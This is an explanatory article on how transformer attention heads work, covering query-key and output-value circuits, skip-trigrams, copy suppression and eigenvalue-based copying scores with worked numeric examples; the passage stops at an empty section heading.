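# Query-key and output-value circuits: what determines what an attention head does

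## How an attention head reads and writes

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes information from one place in a text and adds it at another. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the first transformer, which they used for translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. GPT-style models keep only the decoder and use it to predict the next piece of text from everything before it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Much of the most detailed work on single heads, though, concerns GPT-2 small, a small and old model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

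### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). The space before a word is usually part of the word's token, so the same word can be split differently with and without the space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front of it and two tokens ("R" and "alph") without.

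The embedding matrix holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 looks up the vector of every token in the text and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each position. This vector has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2.

Each layer then changes the stream twice. The attention heads first bring in information from other positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, then processes each position on its own. Both compute a vector from the stream and add it back, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.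 A component can't overwrite what an earlier one wrote, but it can cancel it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Every token $w$ has its own unembedding vector $u_w$, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final stream $x_i$ at position $i$:

$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot x_i$$

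A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, near zero when they are close to perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. So a component has to add a vector that points along the unembedding vector of "love" to raise that token's logit, or one that points the opposite way to lower it.

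The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A logit is therefore meaningful only relative to the others. For example, a head that adds 2 to the logit of "love" makes "love" more likely only if it doesn't also add 2 to every other logit.

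GPT-2 also applies layer normalisation before each attention layer and MLP, and once more before the unembedding. This step centres the vector, rescales it to a standard size and applies a learned linear map. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. They also leave out the constant bias terms. These two simplifications make it possible to describe a head in a few lines of algebra.

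### One head, step by step

An attention head reads from one or more source positions $j$ and writes at a destination position $i$. "Reading", "writing" and "attending" are the field's usual words for matrix multiplications.

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, project the stream down to a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the fourth, $W_O$, projects back up to full width. The head begins by computing a query at the destination, and a key and a value at each source:

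$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Queries and keys serve only for matching. The value holds the content that the head will move if the match succeeds.

Next the head scores each source by taking the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key, and divides by the square root of $d_h$, the length of these short vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

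The division keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_h$, so with 64 entries its typical size would be about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes, which makes learning very slow.

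The head then applies the causal mask, which sets the score of every source later than the destination to minus infinity, giving those sources a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could predict the next token by attending to it.

Softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities, now turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

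Suppose a head has queries and keys of length 4, and the destination can attend to three tokens, whose keys have dot products of 6, 2 and 2 with its query. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 3, 1 and 1, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. Without the division, the first token would have received about 96%. The full table of weights, with one row for each destination and one column for each source, is called the attention pattern.

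The formula makes each row of these weights sum to one, so a head must distribute its full attention across the sources even when none is a good match. It also keeps every weight from being negative, so attention can scale a source's contribution from almost nothing up to its full size but cannot reverse its sign.

The head then mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and the output matrix converts the mixture into a vector of full width:

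$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

That vector, $h_i$, is the head's output at the destination, and the model adds it to the residual stream there. The same computation runs at every position at once.

### Why the heads of a layer add up

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step differently. In their version, a layer strings the mixtures $r$ from all its heads into one long vector and multiplies this by one large output matrix, which makes it look as if the heads were blended together. Elhage and colleagues showed that no blending takes place. Cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

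$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

In the 2017 transformer, the stream was 512 numbers wide and each layer had eight heads of 64, so the output matrix splits into eight blocks of 512 by 64, one for each head. Each head's block acts as its own output matrix and produces the vector that the head adds to the stream. Programmers instead join the heads' outputs and multiply them by the full matrix once, because this gives the same result and runs faster. All the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it, so none can influence another in the same layer.

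The final stream is a sum of separate contributions and the unembedding is linear, so Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum of one term per head, one per MLP and one for the original embedding. For GPT-2 small that makes 144 + 12 + 1 = 157 terms. The terms are not quite separate, because the final layer normalisation scales them by a factor that depends on the whole stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, met this problem when they compared head outputs with unembedding vectors. They acknowledged that their dot products were not properly scaled, and reported that more complicated corrections gave similar results.

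One can go further and divide a head's own term by source token, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does in a study of how models recall facts. Seen from destination $i$, the source $j$ contributes this much to the logit of token $w$:

$$A_{ij} \times \left( u_w \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j \right)$$

The first factor comes from the query and key matrices, and the second comes from the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues combine each pair into a single matrix, one for the query-key circuit and one for the output-value circuit. The first factor is never negative, so only the second determines whether the head raises or lowers the logit of $w$ when it reads from a given source.

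Heads affect one another even though their outputs are simply added to the stream. Heads in later layers read a stream that contains the outputs of earlier ones, and those outputs can change both where the later heads attend and what they move. The sum of 157 terms correctly describes a single run of the model, but we can't use it to predict what the other 156 terms would be if one head were missing.

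### Names and instruments

Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. L10H7, for example, is the eighth head of the eleventh layer. Wang and colleagues write it as 10.7.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, is one of three tools that recur in work on heads like this one. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, which gives the prediction the model would make if, in the words of *What do your logits know?* (2026), "nothing more is added to the residual stream". This view is partial, as nostalgebraist warned at the outset, because the stream may hold information other than a guess about the next token.

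Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some dataset, and the damage to the model's predictions shows what the component contributed. Wang and colleagues preferred it to setting the output to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average. What the ablation removes depends on the dataset. For a head that outputs names, averaging over sentences with different names removes the information about which name it was but keeps the information that it was a name.

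A head's direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the logits without passing through later components. The simplest way to estimate it, called direct logit attribution, is to take the dot product of the head's output with a token's unembedding vector. Wang and colleagues used a looser definition in their experiments that also counted paths through later MLPs, but not through later heads.

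### What the attention pattern leaves out

The attention pattern is the easiest quantity inside a head to inspect. It is a table of numbers between 0 and 1, with words along both sides, and one can plot it for any sentence. Vaswani and colleagues did so in 2017. They suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, and noted that many of their heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence. The habit of naming heads by where they attend grew from there. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe Previous Token Heads, which attend to the token just before, and Duplicate Token Heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. They acknowledged that they had not yet examined the output-value matrix of the Duplicate Token Heads, which determines what those heads write.

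But the attention pattern contains only the first of the two factors. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that places digits in a grid. One head's attention map shows that it gathers information from digits placed in the middle columns, but not what it does with that information. It took direct logit attribution to show that the head lowers the logits of digits already present in its part of the grid and raises those of digits still absent.

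Two heads can have identical attention patterns and opposite effects on the model's prediction. Suppose a model has to predict the word after "All's fair in love and", an example from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), and two heads each give 80% of their attention to "love". In the first head, the value and output matrices turn "love" into a vector that points along its own unembedding vector, so that full attention would add 2.5 to its logit and 80% attention adds 2. The second head has the same numbers with the opposite sign, so it subtracts 2. Relative to any token whose logit the heads don't change, the first head makes "love" about seven times more likely and the second makes it about seven times less likely, which helps the model predict "war". McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 behaves like the second head, attending to a word the model is about to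 repeat and lowering that word's logit. How much of a head's role can one learn from the attention pattern alone, how much from the output-value weights alone, and how much only from the two together?

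## The query-key circuit and the output-value circuit

The attention weight depends on one pair of weight matrices, and the term it multiplies depends on another. The two matrices in each pair always act together, so Elhage and colleagues could replace each pair with its product. These two products determine everything the head does.

### From four matrices to two

The score of source $j$ at destination $i$ is the dot product of a query and a key. As a matrix product, with $\top$ for the transpose (a matrix with its rows and columns swapped), it becomes

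$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \left( W_Q^\top W_K \right) x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The query and key matrices appear only as the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ shrinks every score by the same factor, so we can fold it into this matrix.

The output simplifies in the same way. In the original formula $W_O$ multiplies a weighted sum of values, but the weights are ordinary numbers, so $W_O$ can just as well multiply each term of the sum:

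$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \left( W_O W_V \right) x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

$W_{QK}$ takes one vector from the destination and one from the source and returns a single number. $W_{OV}$ takes the source's vector and returns the vector that the head would add at the destination if it gave that source all its attention.

The individual entries of a query, key or value therefore have no fixed meaning. If we double every entry of $W_Q$ and halve every entry of $W_K$, all the queries and keys change, but $W_{QK}$ and the head's behaviour stay the same. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues see little sense in asking what the 17th entry of a key stands for.

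Most of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied have 12 heads of width 64 and a residual stream of width 768. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ then have 768 × 768 entries each, about 590,000. Their rank, the number of independent directions in their output, is at most 64 because the head's intermediate vectors have only 64 entries. So a head can pick up at most 64 of a source's 768 independent directions and loses the rest. The multiplied-out matrices are used for analysis, while models run with the narrow factors, which give the same result with far less arithmetic.

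The two operations also work along different dimensions of the data. If we stack the residual stream vectors into a matrix $X$, with one row per position, the head's whole output is

$$H = A\, X\, W_{OV}^\top$$

The attention pattern $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left and mixes its rows, so it moves information between positions. $W_{OV}$ multiplies from the right and transforms each row independently. Mixing the rows before or after this transformation gives the same $H$. Elhage and colleagues write the combined operation as a tensor product, $A \otimes W_{OV}$, and conclude that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what it reads and how it writes it.

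Notation and terminology vary between works. Ferrando and colleagues treat vectors as rows, so their OV matrix is $W_V W_O$, and they credit the rearrangement to both a 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues and Elhage's group. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call the part that determines where a head attends the "QK unit" and the part that determines what it transmits the "OV unit". "Circuit" can also mean any set of components that together perform a task, such as the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. The QK and OV circuits are much smaller, since each belongs to one head.

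### Two tables with a row and a column for every token

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ act on residual stream vectors, which people can't read. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, however, the stream that a head reads contains only token embeddings, and its output goes straight to the unembedding. We can therefore extend both matrices until they begin and end at tokens. Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying it by the embedding matrix $W_E$ picks out that token's embedding. Let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix. Leaving position aside for the moment, the logits at position $i$ are

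$$W_U W_E\, t_i \; + \; \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij} \left( W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E \right) t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, on which the current token influences the prediction without passing through any head. It can only capture which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". The rest is a sum over heads and source tokens, and the matrix in brackets is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The attention scores come from a second table of the same size, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$.

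| | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ (QK) | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ (OV) |
|---|---|---|
| Row | destination token | output token, whose logit changes |
| Column | source token | source token |
| Entry | attention score, before the softmax | change in the logit if the source gets all the attention |

In the OV table, the column for "love" lists the head's effect on every logit when it attends to "love". The entry in the row for "war" is the effect on the logit for "war". The entry in the row for "love", on the table's diagonal, is the effect on the logit for "love" itself. A copying head has mostly positive entries on the diagonal, although the exact test for copying is somewhat disputed.

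With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. They can't all vary independently, because the head's vectors are much narrower than the vocabulary. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) uses the same two tables to study how many facts a one-layer model can store. It gives the width of the query and key vectors as the upper limit on the query-key table's rank, and the width of the value vectors as the limit for the output-value table. With a width of 64, about 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion entries in a table. The paper also allows the two widths to differ, and finds that the model's capacity depends more on the value width than on the query-key width.

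A score in the QK table can be interpreted only relative to the other scores in its row, because the softmax compares only those. A source token that scores 5 receives about 94% of the attention if the text has nine other sources that all score 0, but less than 5% if one of them scores 8 instead. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that scores for different destination tokens aren't comparable, and that they know of no clearly right way to normalise them. Entries in the OV table have to be compared within a column, because only differences between logits matter.

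Neither table includes position. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so they affect a head's queries and keys and also pass through its OV matrix. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues add them only to the input of the query and key matrices, so the OV table is exact and only the QK table needs correcting.

### The attention pattern and the rule behind it

The QK circuit is the rule that produces a head's attention weights for any input, and an attention pattern is the set of weights it produces for one input. One can plot a pattern and read it directly, but the plot doesn't show how the head would attend on another input. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which proposes a transformer with human-readable value vectors, conflates the QK circuit with the attention map and calls the circuit already legible because one can plot and read an attention pattern.

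*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, examines one-layer, one-head transformers trained to output the largest number in a list of two to six integers between 0 and 63. The head at the last position attends mostly to 59 in the list 52, 59, and mostly to 61 in the list 35, 14, 47, 61, 38, 54. These individual cases suggest a rule, and the QK table for the two-number model lets one check it for every possible pair. When position vectors are included, the table shows that larger numbers get higher scores from the last position throughout the range, a pattern that is unintelligible without those vectors. The OV table has a bright diagonal, which means that the head most raises the logit of whichever number it attends to. Together these two facts explain how the model finds the maximum, and one can read both from the weights without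 running the model on any list.

Two heads can also produce the same attention pattern by different rules. For example, one head might always attend to the preceding token, while another attends to nouns that could plausibly come next. In the text "All's fair in love and", both heads attend from "and" to "love", and their attention weights may be identical. If the text is changed to "In love, all's fair, and", the first head attends to the comma, while the second still attends to "love". Telling the heads apart requires either testing more inputs or examining the QK circuit itself.

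In a larger model, the QK circuit is much harder to read than the patterns it produces, and researchers are still developing methods for reading it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the directions in queries and keys that encode particular features, such as the semantic category of a word. The paper relies on the score being bilinear. With the key held fixed, the score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into parts splits the score into matching parts. This gives the share of a score that each known feature accounts for and the share that none of them explains, neither of which can be read from a plot of the pattern.

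### Freezing the attention pattern

The OV table describes what happens when a head attends to a token, but in a running model the attention depends on the same tokens. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to defend studying the two circuits separately. They imagine running the model on a text and recording every head's attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of those the model would compute.

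If we ignore layer normalisation, every step in the second run of an attention-only model is an addition or a multiplication by a fixed matrix. The logits are therefore a linear function of the input tokens, so each token makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. Suppose the recorded weight on "love" is 0.8 and we replace "love" with "hate" before the second run. In a one-layer model, the head's contribution to the logits at the end of the text changes by exactly 0.8 times the difference between the "hate" column and the "love" column of its OV table, which we can calculate without rerunning the model.

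The experiment shows that all the non-linearity in such a model comes from computing its attention patterns. Given the patterns, the OV circuits account for the rest exactly. Elhage and colleagues also froze the recorded patterns in a two-layer model and removed the paths that carry information through the value side of one head and then another. They found that these paths contributed little.

But the second run doesn't predict what the unmodified model would do with the new text. Replacing "love" with "hate" changes the keys, so the head might attend to different tokens. The linearity also depends on the simplifications. GPT-2's MLPs apply a non-linear function, and the scaling in its layer normalisation depends on the input, so GPT-2 is still non-linear when its attention is frozen.

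Adding an MLP to a one-layer model leaves the QK table unchanged, because attention comes first, but the OV path gains a branch through the MLP. *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* splits this branch at the non-linear step into two tables, one from source tokens to the inputs of the MLP's neurons and another from the neurons to the logits. In a model trained to add two integers, the first table showed that the input to many neurons rises and falls periodically as the attended integer grows. This pattern turned out to be part of a trigonometric method of addition, but the table would have been hard to interpret without the rest of the model.

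### One pattern and two predictions

The two heads from the earlier example each give 80% of their attention to "love" at the end of "All's fair in love and". Suppose the OV entry from "love" to "love" is +3 in the first head and −3 in the second. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that "love" and "war" are the only candidates, with starting logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and that neither head affects the logit of "war" or writes anything relevant with its remaining attention.

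With two candidates, the softmax depends only on the gap $g$ between their logits, and the probability of "love" is $1/(1 + e^{-g})$. The starting gap is 0.5.

| | Change in logit of "love" | Gap | Probability of "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| First head only | 0.8 × 3 = +2.4 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Second head only | 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

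When both heads attend strongly to "love", their effects cancel, so the model can make the same prediction as one in which neither head does.

Training can produce a head of the second type. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examines a small model that predicts sequences of vectors, where a fixed rule generates each vector from the one before. In L2H0, the QK circuit looks like an identity matrix, with positive entries along the diagonal and little elsewhere, so the head scores a source highly when its vector resembles the destination's. The OV circuit looks like the negative of an identity matrix, so the head writes the negative of whatever it attends to. Neither match can be exact, because a full identity matrix has a higher rank than the head's narrow vectors allow. The paper therefore had to substitute a low-rank approximation of the identity when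 testing its interpretation of the QK circuits. Flipping the sign of the OV matrix in this head alone would leave its attention on a given input unchanged, but the head would copy what it attends to instead of subtracting it.

### Skip-trigrams

The QK and OV tables of a head in a one-layer transformer share the source token, so combining an entry from each for the same source token gives a triple of source, destination and output tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram and write it as [source]… [destination][output]. When the destination token appears after the source token, the head changes the logit of the output token.

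Many of the strongest skip-trigrams copy the source token, but only to places where it would be plausible. One variant handles words that the tokeniser splits when no space comes first. For example, " Ralph" is a single token, but "Ralph" without the space becomes "R" and "alph", so some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other skip-trigrams store facts. One head raises the logit of "nes" when the current token is "K" and "Israel" appears earlier in the text, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

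Elhage and colleagues wrote that these skip-trigrams can be read directly off the weights. *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is false as a mathematical claim, because source tokens compete for attention. Its counterexample is the task of predicting the last token of the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. No single earlier token helps predict the ending, since each leaves T at 50%, so no sum of skip-trigrams can solve the task.

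But a single layer with two heads can. At Q, the first head gives B a very high score, C and D moderate scores, and A a very low score. If the string begins with B, B gets nearly all the attention, but its OV column is zero, so the head writes almost nothing. If the string begins with A, the attention goes to C or D, and the head writes T or F accordingly. The second head does the same with A and B exchanged and the answers reversed.

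One of the framework paper's authors replied that he sees this as competition between skip-trigrams, much as one protein can block another from binding, and conceded he hadn't realised it could produce such behaviour. Both sides agree about the mathematics. The QK table gives every score exactly, but the attention weight a source receives depends on everything else in the text, so skip-trigrams are not independent rules. Elhage and colleagues had noted this dependence in an aside but didn't follow it up. The output a source contributes per unit of attention still depends only on that source.

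### Why "keep in mind" also raises "keep in bay"

Splitting a head into two tables also limits what it can express. For a source $a$, a destination $b$ and an output $c$, the head's effect has the form

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) \times f_2(a, c)$$

where $f_1$ is the attention weight and $f_2$ the OV entry. Strictly, $f_1$ also depends on the competing sources, but nowhere does the destination meet the output. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". If one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

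In an example with invented numbers, the head gives "keep" 0.6 of its attention when attending from "in" and 0.5 from "at". The OV entries from "keep" are 3 for "mind" and 4 for "bay".

| Destination | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" (attention 0.6) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| "at" (attention 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.0 |

After "keep … in", the head raises "bay" more than "mind", and choosing different numbers won't solve the problem. The amount by which "keep" favours "mind" over "bay" is the attention weight times the difference between the two OV entries. The destination affects only the weight, which is never negative, so it can change how strongly the head favours one word over the other but can't reverse the preference.

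Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and report finding them often. They suspect that the trade benefits the model on balance, but they didn't measure how much it reduces prediction accuracy. Other parts of the model can make up for some of the damage. The direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in" whether or not "keep" came earlier, since "in bay" is a rare phrase. A second head can also take over one of the phrases, so that one head attends to "keep" from "in" and makes "mind" more likely, while the other attends to it from "at" and makes "bay" more likely, but this uses up heads. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* explains that the OV circuit has access only to the source token, so when more skip-trigrams share a source than there are heads, the model can't give each its own head and may have to spread them across several.

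An MLP after the attention layer removes the restriction, because it processes what the head has brought from the source together with the destination token's own embedding. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) shows this in a one-layer model trained on simple stories. The model's MLP is bilinear, so the interactions between pairs of inputs can be read from its weights. For L0H2 with the quotation mark as output, 99 of the 100 largest weights combine a speech verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" as the source with a comma or colon as the destination. Each weight belongs to a triple of source, destination and output, so the weights can be large for one combination of verb and punctuation mark and small for another, which the product of $f_1$ and $f_2$ doesn't allow.

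## How copying and suppression are measured in the output-value circuit

A head copies a token if attending to it makes that token more likely to come next, and suppresses it if attending to it makes the token less likely. Researchers measure copying and suppression in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same head.

### What counts as copying

Let $m_{wt}$ be the entry in row $w$ and column $t$ of the OV table. Suppose the head gives the token $t$ all its attention, and the model would give each token $w$ the probability $p_w$ without this head. The softmax then changes the probability of $t$ to

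$$p_t' = \frac{p_t\, e^{m_{tt}}}{\sum_w p_w\, e^{m_{wt}}}$$

The denominator is the average of the factors $e^{m_{wt}}$ over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. So $t$ becomes more likely exactly when its factor is above this average. But the average depends on what the rest of the model predicts, which isn't in the table, so a measure that uses only the weights has to compare $m_{tt}$ with something else, such as zero or the other entries in its column.

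A head is usually called a copying head if it raises the logit of the token it attends to by any amount. A negative head mainly lowers the logits of particular tokens, usually those it attends to. McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression more narrowly, requiring that earlier layers already predict a token from the text and that the head attend to that token and lower its logit. OV weights can show that a head would suppress a token if it attended to it, but not that the head attends to the tokens the model is about to repeat.

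### The diagonal and the rank within a column

The simplest measure is the diagonal of the OV table, where each entry $m_{tt}$ gives a token's effect on its own logit. Elhage and colleagues found that these entries strongly tend to be positive in their one-layer model.

However, a positive entry doesn't guarantee copying. Suppose a column adds 1 to the token's own logit and 5 to every other. In a vocabulary of three equally likely tokens, full attention to the token would reduce its probability from 33% to about 0.9%. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so this column has the same effect as one that subtracts 4 from the token's own logit and leaves the others unchanged.

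Subtracting each column's mean from its entries removes the common shift, but a token with an above-average entry can still lose probability if the head raises another likely token more. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the token it attends to, 3 to the logit of one other token, and nothing to the rest of a large vocabulary. If those two tokens each start at 40% probability, the attended token falls to about 12%, although its entry is well above the column's mean.

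Diagonal entries also grow with the lengths of the vectors used to compute them. If one token's unembedding vector is twice as long as another's, its entry is twice as large for the same angle between that vector and the head's output. An average over the diagonal can therefore reflect a minority of tokens with long vectors.

For these reasons, researchers often use the rank of the token's own entry within its column. Neither a common shift nor the positive scaling from the final layer normalisation changes the order of the entries. By the formula above, if $m_{tt}$ is the largest entry in its column, its factor can't be below the weighted average, so attending to $t$ can't make $t$ less likely, whatever the rest of the model predicts. If $m_{tt}$ is the smallest entry, attending to $t$ can't make $t$ more likely.

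Between these extremes, lowering a token's logit doesn't guarantee that the token becomes less likely. Suppose that when a head attends to " prisons", it lowers the logit of " prison" by 3 and the logit of " prisons" by 2. If the model was almost certain of " prison", the head makes " prisons" more likely, because it lowers the logit of " prison" by more.

Elhage and colleagues suggest counting how often attending to a token raises its own logit more than any other, or how often its logit is among the $k$ raised most. The second count allows for near-duplicates, such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. To measure suppression, McDougall and colleagues count how often a token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it. This is true of about 85% of GPT-2 small's tokens in head L10H7, compared with 0.02% if the logits were ranked at random.

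Ranks have two weaknesses. They ignore the size of the effect, so a head that adds 0.01 to a token's own logit and nothing to any other gets a perfect rank while barely affecting the prediction. Summarizing them as a share of the vocabulary also counts every token equally, however often it occurs in text. Many of the tokens that L10H7 fails to suppress are function words such as "of", "the" and "that", which are far more frequent than most of the words it does suppress. McDougall and colleagues note that function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 small.

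### The eigenvalue score

The diagonal and the ranks test tokens one at a time. Elhage and colleagues wanted one number for a whole head, and one that would also detect copying by groups of tokens. They used eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of the OV table $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

$$M v = \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, which might be all plural words or all the spellings of one word. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises its logits. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words, and attending to one group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's.

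The score adds up the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their magnitudes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. For a head of width 64, the full table has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. The table is the product of $W_U W_O$ and $W_V W_E$. Multiplying these two matrices in the opposite order gives a 64 by 64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can compute them without building the full table.

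The score of a random matrix should be close to zero, because its positive and negative eigenvalues tend to balance. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this balance in the OV circuits of a newly initialised model. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model had clearly positive scores, which agreed with their inspection of the tables by hand.

The researchers also applied this score to query-key circuits, where a positive value indicates that a head attends to tokens matching the current one. In a two-layer model, they used both scores to check their account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. All the induction heads scored near the top on both. The researchers had identified these heads by how strongly each interacted with a first-layer head, regardless of sign, so high positive scores weren't guaranteed.

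#### A perfect score without copying

But a head can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and this OV table:

| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of A | −1 | −3 |
| Change in logit of B | 2 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 3/3 = 1, the highest possible. But the head promotes B whichever token it attends to, and it lowers A's logit when it attends to A.

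The cause is that the two eigenvectors, $(3, -2)$ and $(1, -1)$, are only about 11 degrees apart. To express A by itself, one has to take the first and subtract twice the second:

$$(1, 0) = (3, -2) - 2\,(1, -1)$$

Applying the table leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, which gives $(3, -2) - 4\,(1, -1) = (-1, 2)$. Both parts are scaled by positive numbers, but only the subtracted part grows, and this reverses the sign for A. This couldn't happen if the eigenvectors were at right angles, but nothing in a transformer requires them to be.

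A simple rank test does better here. B's entry is the highest in its own column and A's is not, so the head passes the test for one of the two tokens.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that such matrices exist and described positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying "on average". The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so a large positive entry for one token can outweigh a negative one for another. They still considered a high score strong evidence of copying, because it is unlikely to arise by chance and matched the other measures in their models.

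Because of the same identity, a shift common to all logits can distort the score, just as it distorts the diagonal. If three tokens each add 1 to their own logit and 5 to the other two, the eigenvalues are 11, −4 and −4, and the score is 3/19, or about +0.16. Subtracting the column means changes the eigenvalues to 0, −4 and −4, and the score to −1. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the head suppresses every token it attends to. But this centring doesn't correct the score in the example with A and B, where the eigenvalues become 0 and 2 and the score remains 1.

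#### Complex eigenvalues

Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs and indicate that the table rotates some combinations of tokens into others. For example, if attending to A promotes B, attending to B promotes C, and attending to C promotes A, all by the same amount, the score is exactly zero. So a head with a clear, regular function can still score near zero.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found a less clear-cut case in a model with one layer, two heads and a vocabulary of eight tokens. The model sees two names, followed by one of them again, and has to predict the name that wasn't repeated. The first head's OV eigenvalues indicate that it simply copies. In the second head, half of the eigenvalues are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari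 interprets this as a mixture of copying and subtraction. Running the model gives clearer evidence, because the second head's output points mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. The head therefore promotes the correct name and suppresses the incorrect one, but a single score averages these effects and shows neither.

Negative eigenvalues are ambiguous too. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mostly to the current token and whose $W_{OV}$ has large negative eigenvalues. They suggested that these heads might delete information from the residual stream so that later layers can reuse the space. Such a head writes the negative of what it reads, as a suppressing head does, but its function may have little to do with the next token's logit.

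### The copy score on names

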